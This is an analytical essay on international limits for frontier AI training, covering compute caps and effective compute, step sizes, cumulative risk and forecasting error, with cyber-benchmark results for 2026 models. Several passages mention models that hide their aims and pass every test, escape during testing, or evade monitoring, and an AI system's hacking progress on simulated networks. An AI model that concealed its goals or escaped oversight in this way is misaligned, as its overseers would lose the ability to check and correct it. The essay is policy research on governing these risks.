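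The figure for 2040 is probably too high, because some experiments take a fixed time no matter how many chips are available, and those delays would take up most of the time as everything else sped up. But even a much smaller acceleration could leave other governments no time to respond. Davidson adds that a defector could immediately use every published method that the participating governments had banned, and that by then more companies and countries would have enough chips to try. Each would have reason to defect first for fear that another might.

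How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would happen anyway and would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented it, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

The plan includes a rule for destroying new data centres if the deal ends. Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the aim is to return the world to roughly where it stood before the deal. The United States would build nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working, so each side could switch off the other's chips as well as destroy the buildings.

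For this to work, inspectors must notice the cheating within days, or the intelligence explosion may already be over. The other side must then act before the cheating side can defend its sites or copy its models elsewhere. If a third power such as Europe were also in the race, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy European data centres.

Davidson's main doubt is whether a government would go through with destroying a cheat's data centres. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear strikes, and the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres, because China would lose its own in return. The cheat could also rebuild unless its chip factories and robot-run industry were destroyed too, and by the late 2030s these would make up most of the physical economy. The critic who asked whether *AI 2040* is actually a deal adds that radar can show that missiles are in the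 air, but governments would probably learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who disagreed with one another.

The reply therefore answers the objection only if detection is very fast and a government is willing to sacrifice much of its economy on disputed evidence. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval, which shows how hard it is to make the threat believable. Even a perfect strike would not restore the earlier position, because everyone would keep the algorithms published in the meantime.

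Davidson leans towards the reverse order, which is to stop building chips and factories and let capability rise slowly through software. Governments can add chips later if they need them, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies depended on. He concedes that this approach has a serious drawback. Smaller models may need to reason in internal numbers that people can't read, whereas larger ones can reason in readable text. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

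A stepwise cap alone does not remove this problem. If chip production grew at the same 3.2-fold annual rate as the cap, the gap in the table would stay constant, but the total stock would be about 100,000 times larger after ten years. To address Davidson's objection, a government would have to limit the number of chips as well as the size of training runs.

### The case for not resuming

MIRI's researchers reject steps for a different reason. If the first serious failure is irreversible, tests can't include it, so a good result at one level does not justify trying the next. *If Anyone Builds It* advises governments against starting with smaller measures, on the grounds that the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. Kokotajlo himself puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A. Small risks at individual steps also add up, which affects how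 large each step should be.

Soares, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects humans and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest finding would probably be that modern methods can't safely produce superintelligence, and that people would continue anyway. He still sees some value in Plan A because its evidence might persuade leaders to shut everything down. Plan A is sympathetic to a shutdown but argues that it would be unstable and hard to sell, since participants would have few benefits to lose by leaving.

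An indefinite halt also needs a plan for using the time. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to make humans more intelligent, so that enhanced researchers could solve alignment. He expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade, because biology is slow, and doubts that governments could prevent secret work on algorithms for that long.

The two positions have more similar rules than the argument between them suggests. A stepwise scheme in which no model ever passes is an indefinite halt. MIRI's thresholds aren't fixed either, because the draft treaty allows a simple majority of the members present on a fifteen-seat council to change them. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the cap. The main disagreement is over whether any test of a weaker model could justify building a stronger one. A test plausibly could for abilities that develop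 gradually, such as breaking into networks. But nobody yet has a test that would establish whether a model is hiding its aims, and the case for steps depends on researchers developing one before the cap reaches the level where they need it.

### Cost and power

Other critics oppose any halt. Carlsmith summarises an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, for people alive today, a delay of more than a few years is hard to justify, because safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives and some of them die every year. If p is the chance that superintelligence built now would kill everyone, and h is the yearly risk of death that a safe one would remove, a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers p by more than about h × (1 − p).

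Carlsmith sets h at 0.75 per cent, based on 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If p is 20 per cent, a year's delay must then reduce the danger by 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's higher figure for h, 2.5 per cent, raises that to two points. Carlsmith thinks the early years of a slowdown would easily reduce the danger by up to one point a year, though perhaps not for decades, and he gives future generations much more weight than this calculation does. The calculation favours a decision that governments can revisit, because the benefit of waiting will change depending on how research goes. However, nobody can measure p to within a percentage point.

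Other critics fear the controls more than the delay. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett think a long ban would need a global police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that long restrictions on other technologies have not led to one. But a ban on AI training would need wider controls the longer it lasted, because dangerous training needs less hardware as algorithms improve. Inspectors who began with a few hundred large data centres would eventually have to watch university computer rooms. This is a reason to prefer steps to a very long halt, provided the time goes into making the next models safe.

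In one respect, raising the limit in steps concentrates power more than a plain halt does. Inspectors can enforce a halt by counting chips and operations, but to approve a stronger model they must understand how its developer trained it. Within one country, a regulator can review these secret methods without building AI itself, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without making them. Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body between rival states. If Chinese staff helped review an American safety case, the US government would assume that the Chinese government had learned the methods.

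Governments could avoid this by merging their projects, which would put the most powerful AI under a single authority. Under Plan A, developers would instead publish their methods, which spreads power but removes the leading country's advantage. Davidson notes that the American share of the world's compute falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent. If the deal then failed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would enter the race in a much stronger position than it has today.

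## What should a step be measured in?

The calculations above measure steps in raw operations, so a tenfold step means ten times as many FLOP. But better algorithms get more out of each operation, and the same tenfold step can bring a much bigger jump in ability in one year than in another. An authority could instead measure steps in effective compute, which adjusts the count for better algorithms, or in what the trained models can do. The choice depends on whether developers and inspectors can know the figure before training begins, whether outsiders can check it, and whether equal figures mean roughly equal danger.

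### Counting the operations

Raw compute does well on the first two points. A developer can calculate the total before training starts from the number of parameters and the amount of text. Inspectors can check that total against the hardware, because 100,000 chips at the working speed in the earlier example complete only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, describe a system in which chips report their use directly to an international agency. Chips in large clusters would also need regular permission from a remote controller to keep running.

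Deciding which operations to count is harder. Counting only pretraining, for example, leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. OpenAI's o3 had roughly the same loss and scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

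Models such as o1 also write out long reasoning before they answer, so some of their ability comes from computation during use, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Keep the Future Human therefore pairs a training cap of 10^27 FLOP with a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model. At the working speed used above, reaching that limit would take 250,000 chips, so it would affect only very large operations.

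Distillation also leaves compute out of a narrow count. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with little compute. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the student took 10^24, a narrow count includes only the 10^24. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for allowing this, and proposes counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the finished system. Training on synthetic data written by another model creates the same problem.

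The most complete method is the "compute causal graph" in Keep the Future Human. Like the Alignment Forum proposal, it counts the compute used to train the earlier models behind a finished one. It also counts every other computation whose result could have changed the model, including data preparation. It stops tracing where a person significantly changed the material, and it includes doubtful cases. For the student above, the total is at least 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the narrow figure.

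This method still leaves out trial models that people examined and discarded. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP on thousands of experiments, find a very efficient recipe and report only the final run. Tracing can also fail when records are missing. A company that distils a competitor's model seldom knows how much compute went into it, though an authority with access to every developer's records could supply the figure. AI-written text that developers collect from the web has no such records, so it needs a cut-off date like the one in the Alignment Forum proposal.

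### Adjusting for better algorithms

Even a perfect count of operations becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = raw training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Suppose a halt begins with a cap of 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of the same size a year later produces a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. If the authority then raises the raw cap tenfold, developers can train with 6 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, which is 60 times the original level.

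Effective compute also rises if the authority leaves the raw cap unchanged. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows tenfold in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years). Over a two-year cycle it grows 36-fold, and a tenfold raw step at the end makes the total 360-fold. Carlsmith uses a slower estimate, in which efficiency doubles every eight months and tenfold growth takes about 27 months. A secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about 15 months at the faster rate, and in a little over two years at the slower one.

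To reach their figure, Ho and colleagues first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then related the score C to training compute F with the formula C = k × ln F + b, where k is how much the score rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To measure k, they needed families of models that shared algorithms and data but differed in size. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which raises the score as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

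The result depends heavily on k. Taken separately, the three families give yearly gains of four, five and twenty times, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. A frozen cap drifts by a factor of ten in 20 months at four times a year, and in nine months at twenty times. The researchers trust the family behind the highest figure least but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assumed that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

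Progress may also have sped up since they made the estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's data on 13 models, that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of the change, and OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the figure doesn't translate directly into an efficiency gain. Still, it makes a sixfold rate look less safe as an upper limit.

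But a halt might slow the gain. Researchers develop new methods by running experiments, and a ban on large experiments would give them less evidence. Some methods also help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented figures to show how this can inflate estimates of the gain. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, the gain looks like 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the gain at constant compute would be only 2.5-fold.

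The lower figure is the right one for drift under a frozen cap. Davidson guesses that the difference is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Any difference would matter again when the cap rose, because methods that had shown little benefit at the old size could help much more at the new one, and an authority that had measured efficiency only during the halt would then underestimate the effect of its step.

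Effective compute is also hard for outsiders to check, because the efficiency gain depends on methods that developers keep secret. Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusually broad access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even an inspector with full access might be unable to settle on one number.

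### What Anthropic's figures do to a raw cap

Kaplan writes that recent growth in model capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. This helps explain how most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with considerably less. These totals include reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, according to a discussion under backslashN's post.

According to IT之家, McCandlish says that relying on a 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident in July outside regulation. A halt that started from this threshold would have to treat the models it permitted as potentially dangerous from the first day.

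A single cap on raw compute for all developers would also favour whichever one trained most efficiently. McCandlish thinks Anthropic is more efficient than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, Anthropic could build the strongest models the cap allowed. An equal cap on effective compute would remove this advantage by giving the most efficient company the lowest raw limit, which would penalise it for its own research.

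Some readers concluded that limits on compute had already lost much of their value. One commenter under backslashN's post expects secret projects to be easier than Plan A assumed, which would shorten any safe pause. Nesov replies more cautiously that if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, a copycat would still need 10^26. With 1,000 chips at the earlier working speed, that would take about eight years. A raw compute cap can still hold back a small project, but the delay shrinks each year. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a present-day run of 10^26 after about two years and seven months.

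### Limiting the prediction error

Pretraining loss would account for better pretraining methods without a separate estimate of efficiency. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes it as a shared measure for AI developers. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as it would be with two equally likely options.

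Pachocki's proposal is a kind of stepwise scheme. Developers would agree not to pass a first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set further limits in the same way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects new "transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be.

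Developers can forecast a model's loss before a large run, and outsiders could measure it on a shared set of texts. They would need a common unit of text, such as the character, because Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token.

More seriously, loss can rank models in the wrong order. In Kaplan's figures, reported by 凤凰网科技, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that developers could easily make the measured loss worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick,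 but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual way of splitting text or a new training objective was an evasion or an honest choice.

A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's idea as a start, but they would add limits on algorithmic progress so that companies did not stockpile unused methods.

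### Measuring what models can do

Capability is closest to what a regulator cares about. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 per cent. The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then adjusts them all until the following formula fits the known scores as well as possible:

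expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score is 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On the easy benchmark that anchors the scale (difficulty 0, slope 1), the formula gives them 89 and 93 per cent, which are hard to tell apart. On a hypothetical harder benchmark (difficulty 2.5, slope 3), it gives 23 and 61 per cent. Many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so the method can place models on the same scale even if they have no test in common. The published index uses larger numbers for convenience. The data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on this index in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

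Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so an authority would have to forecast it. At the average value of k, a tenfold increase in compute with unchanged methods adds 0.39 to a model's capability. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 a year, so such a step equals about eight months of progress at that rate. The lowest value of k gives six months and the highest gives ten. An error of that size may be tolerable for one step, but improvements in algorithms between the forecast and the run would add to it.

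A single score can also hide the ability that matters most. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and worse on one that tests understanding of images. A model could stay below a limit on the index and still be unusually good at breaking into networks. The score also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Governments negotiating a limit on the index would therefore have to negotiate which benchmarks go into it as well.

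Equal differences on the scale need not mean equal differences in danger. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A five-point gain might improve a model's programming from weak to average at one level and turn its failed break-ins into successful ones at another. An authority could use the index to see whether a new model was stronger than the last, but would need separate tests for specific dangers.

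### Combining the measures

| Unit | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it keep pace with danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, fully traced | Yes | Mostly, from chips and records | No; better algorithms make each FLOP go further |
| Effective compute | Only with an estimate of efficiency | Only with access to secret methods | Better, but misses computation at the time of use |
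| Pretraining loss | By forecast | Yes, with shared texts and audits | Partly; misses reinforcement learning |
| Measured capability | By forecast | Yes, with access to the model | Best, but only for the abilities tested |

An authority could set its limit in effective compute and regularly convert it into a raw cap that inspectors can enforce:

raw cap = permitted effective compute ÷ efficiency gain since the reference date

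To hold effective compute at 10^26 FLOP while efficiency rises sixfold a year, the authority would lower the raw cap from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. If it instead approved a tenfold step in effective compute after one year, the raw cap would rise only to 1.7 × 10^26. If the same step came after two years, the raw cap would fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^25, even though the authority was allowing stronger models. Under the slower estimate, with efficiency doubling every eight months, a tenfold step after two years would raise the raw cap by a quarter.

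Underestimating the efficiency gain is a more serious error than overestimating it. If the authority assumed a sixfold gain and the true figure was twenty, developers would be training at 3.3 times the intended level after a year. If the true figure was four, they would be training at a third below the intended level, which would delay useful models but add no danger from the new ones. This is a reason to choose a figure towards the high end of the plausible range.

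The authority could also measure efficiency for itself. Every six months it could commission a training run of the same size with the best methods then in use, and work out how much compute the older methods would have needed to match its performance. This would work only if companies disclosed their methods, and they would have a motive to hide new discoveries if each one they reported lowered the cap.

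Capability tests offer some protection, because a score far above what a model's compute predicted would suggest an undisclosed method. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the index usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months of its start, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations without any such change. An unexpected jump should therefore trigger an inspection rather than an automatic cut in the cap.

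Some experts support using several measures together. Most of the 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) favoured several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. Kaplan would track pretraining loss alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *Keep the Future Human* combines a fixed limit on compute with rules based on ability. It would require advance approval for any model that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, however little compute the model takes, and would ban training any model above 10^27 FLOP until countries agree to lift the cap.

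In the earlier example, the authority could combine the measures in a single pilot run. It would approve the run for up to 10^27 FLOP and publish the capability it expected the finished model to have. If the model already had that capability at the halfway test, at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to stop and apply again before using the remaining compute.

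## How large should a step be?

In the imaginary cycle, the authority raised the cap tenfold each time. Smaller steps would keep each new model closer to ones testers have already studied, making it easier to predict. Larger steps would require fewer rounds of testing, and the cap would sooner reach the amount of compute that developers' existing chips can supply.

The number of gates depends on the total increase and the size of each step:

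number of gates = log(total increase) ÷ log(step size)

Going from 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP is a thousandfold increase. It takes three gates with tenfold steps, about six with threefold steps, and ten with twofold steps. These steps are in raw compute, so better algorithms would make each one larger in effect.

If every cycle took two years, as in the earlier example, the three tenfold steps would take six years and the ten twofold steps would take twenty. The overhang would grow in the meantime. In the earlier five-year comparison, two tenfold steps left a roughly tenfold gap, but two twofold steps would have left a 256-fold gap.

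To match the average pace of the tenfold steps, the authority would have to complete each twofold cycle in about seven months. On the 100,000 chips in the example, a run at 2 × 10^26 FLOP takes two months and the final tests take three. That would leave researchers only two months to learn from one model before the next run began.

### How risk adds up over several steps

Suppose each step has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. It then passes safely with probability 1 − p, and if the steps are independent, all n of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

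total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step carries a 2 per cent risk, the total risk is 5.9 per cent for three steps and 18.3 per cent for ten. Ten twofold steps are as safe as three tenfold ones only if the risk of each falls to about 0.6 per cent, or 30 per cent of the original figure. A twofold step is also 30 per cent of the size of a tenfold one, measured in orders of magnitude. Dividing a large step into smaller ones therefore reduces the total risk only if the risk per step falls faster than the size of the step.

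A smaller step might well carry less risk, because forecasts get worse the further testers extrapolate. But some dangers come with every gate, whatever the size of the step. A model may escape during the tests, a thief may steal the weights, or the authority may misread a result. The table uses invented figures to show how much these dangers matter. The middle row uses a step of the square root of ten, about 3.16, so that six steps raise compute exactly a thousandfold.

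| Step | Gates | Total risk if each step carries 2% | If risk falls with the square of the step's length | If 0.5 points of the 2% never fall and the rest falls with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 3.16-fold | 6 | 11.4% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Twofold | 10 | 18.3% | 1.8% | 6.2% |

In the last column, the middle step size is the safest, and twofold steps are slightly riskier than tenfold ones. Nobody knows the real figures, so the table can't show which step size is best, but it does show that the smallest is not necessarily the safest.

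The formula also assumes that the steps fail independently, which is doubtful. If every gate uses the same tests and those tests can't detect a model that hides its aims, such a model will pass at any step size. Small steps would then only limit how far the first dangerous model's training compute exceeds the level where the danger begins. It could be up to twice that level with twofold steps, or up to ten times with tenfold steps.

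### What a scaling law can predict

How far the risk falls with smaller steps depends on how well testers can predict the next model. They can predict its loss fairly well. A scaling law for loss usually takes the form of a power law:

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A and b by fitting the curve to smaller runs.

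With invented but realistic values of E = 1.7, A = 794 and b = 0.15, a run at 10^26 FLOP gives a loss of 1.7 + 0.100 = 1.800. At 10^27 FLOP the second term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.15, or 1.41, and the loss is 1.7 + 0.071 = 1.771. A tenfold step lowers the loss by less than 2 per cent and reduces perplexity from 6.05 to 5.88.

Such a small change in the loss can still matter a great deal, because the loss is an average over all the test text and very little of that text concerns breaking into a network. Long tasks also magnify small gains. If an attack has 32 stages and a model completes each one 90 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole attack 3 per cent of the time (0.9^32). If it completes each stage 97 per cent of the time, it finishes the attack 38 per cent of the time.

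The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw something like this in April 2026. It uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, up from 16 for the previous best model. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Testers who recorded only complete attacks would have had no warning of this, but those who counted steps would have seen that the previous best model already got halfway on average.

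### How far forecasts have missed

Forecasts of particular abilities have much larger errors than forecasts of loss. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models and six benchmarks. For its main forecasts, its paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a general rating from a model's release date, then predicts benchmark scores from that rating.

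Cybench is a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. Apollo Research forecast that models with well-designed supporting software would score 90 per cent on it around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of the benchmark by April 2026, eight months before the central estimate and at the start of the interval.

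The forecasts also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's abilities. Apollo Research predicted that models would score 54 per cent on a programming benchmark in January 2026 with basic supporting software, and 87 per cent with the best available. If an authority elicited abilities poorly at one compute level and well at the next, it could mistake better testing for the effect of extra compute.

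The AI Security Institute had similar trouble with a different measure, the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months three months later. Newer models then beat the projections again. Over a two-year cycle, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

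Progress on general measures of capability can change pace too. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have missed nearly half of the growth since then.

In all of these cases, models improved faster than the earlier figures implied. Most of the forecasts were for a particular date, though, so they included the effects of whatever extra compute and better methods developers would have by then. An authority would know the size of the next run and could forecast from that. It would still need a wide interval, and the recent record suggests leaving more room above its forecast than below.

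### Jumps between models in 2026

Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead.

The evidence on finding new flaws is much less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations rose to 262 per cent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so Epoch AI can't tell how much of the rise came from a better model rather than more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

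Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fit the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. If he is right, part of the jump in capability came from a large increase in scale, and smaller steps would have spread that part over several tests.

By the end of the year the AI Security Institute had a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.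 Even so, the institute had expected the network to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

A second set of tests shows a less abrupt change between two of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On easy challenges it rose from 14 to 63 per cent, and neither model solved any in the highest category. The change from never to always succeeding on Zero Energy therefore partly reflects how difficult that particular test was.

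The largest jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that models must work out without instructions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent (Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026)). In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in November (TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026)).

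The last two figures come from different test setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model had already scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software for carrying hidden reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard setup, the same model scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers chose. Changing the test conditions can therefore move a score across most of the range between failure and perfect, without further training.

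These comparisons are between successive releases, not controlled steps in compute. The newer models may have had more compute, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning or all three, and the companies have not published enough to separate their effects. The results can't show what a tenfold increase in compute would do with everything else unchanged.

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* assumes that progress is smooth enough for tests designed around one level of model to work at the next. The institute's simulated networks went from unbeaten to beaten within months, which weakens that assumption. An authority could reasonably begin with threefold steps, publish its forecast before each one, and move to larger steps only if several forecasts in a row proved accurate.

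### A cap that rises a little every day

If smaller steps are more predictable, the authority might raise the cap continuously instead of in steps, as in the Alignment Forum proposal. The models used to design the tests would then be only slightly smaller than the models being tested. There would also be no single day when all developers could start larger runs at once.

However, training and testing take time, and the cap keeps rising while they go on. This creates a hidden step:

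hidden step = 10^(time to train and test ÷ time for the cap to rise tenfold)

For the daily rise and the 290-day run considered earlier, the hidden step is just over threefold. A continuous schedule at this pace therefore gives testers about as much warning as threefold steps would, but it has no gate at which to stop. If the run and tests took only four months, the hidden step would be about 1.5-fold.

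Continuous increases also bring back some of the pressure to rush. A company whose model reaches today's limit will want to release it before rivals finish slightly larger ones next month. Fixed steps with a common approval date avoid this, and they let the regulator compare models of the same size.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company work out how fast it could safely improve its models' overall abilities and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would let a less cautious competitor overtake it. A binding cap on every developer would make that exception unnecessary, though the authority would still have to find the safe speed.

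The authority could combine the two approaches by tying the cap to the tests. For example, it could set the cap at three times the compute of the largest model that has passed, and recalculate it after each result. The cap would then rise often and by small amounts when testing went quickly, and would automatically stop rising when testing stopped.

### Tests in the middle of a run

A large training run passes through every smaller size, so testers can examine the model before the run finishes. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In a pilot run from scratch to 10^27 FLOP, testers could examine checkpoints at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP. On the hardware in the earlier example, the run would take 290 days and reach those points on days 58, 116 and 232. The authority would get a warning at each doubling without waiting a year each time.

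Training need not stop for every test. If testers spent two weeks testing the checkpoint at 4 × 10^26 FLOP while the run continued, training compute would grow by about 12 per cent. A pause makes sense when a result is worse than forecast or the next doubling is close to a level that the authority fears. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that outside assessments of training runs should become standard practice.

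However, a checkpoint is not equivalent to a finished model trained with the same compute. The developer chose the larger model's size and training schedule for the full run, and the checkpoint has not yet been through reinforcement learning. An unfinished model can seem much weaker than it will be. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but Epoch AI found the version released in April much stronger. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for an earlier one. The newer checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had managed.

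Testers could reduce this error by giving a copy of each checkpoint a short course of reinforcement learning before examining it. They would have to count the extra compute and guard the copy as closely as the original. They would also need to run tests during the second stage of training. Because some abilities appear late, the tests should be more frequent towards the end of the run.

Intermediate tests make a tenfold step easier to defend, provided that inspectors can halt the run. Otherwise, a developer could finish training while disputing a bad result, and the tests would reveal the danger without limiting it.

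### The intervals that Anthropic set itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an early attempt to tie the timing of tests to growth in compute. The first version, published in September 2023, had a three-month testing interval and a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that a model that passed should still be safe with six times the effective compute. Testing again after every fourfold increase would leave a margin of 1.5.

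The company found both rules difficult to follow. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush elicitation. It also says that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It relied on past observations and rough estimates instead. This is direct evidence from a developer that a safe step size was hard to calculate, even for a fourfold increase.

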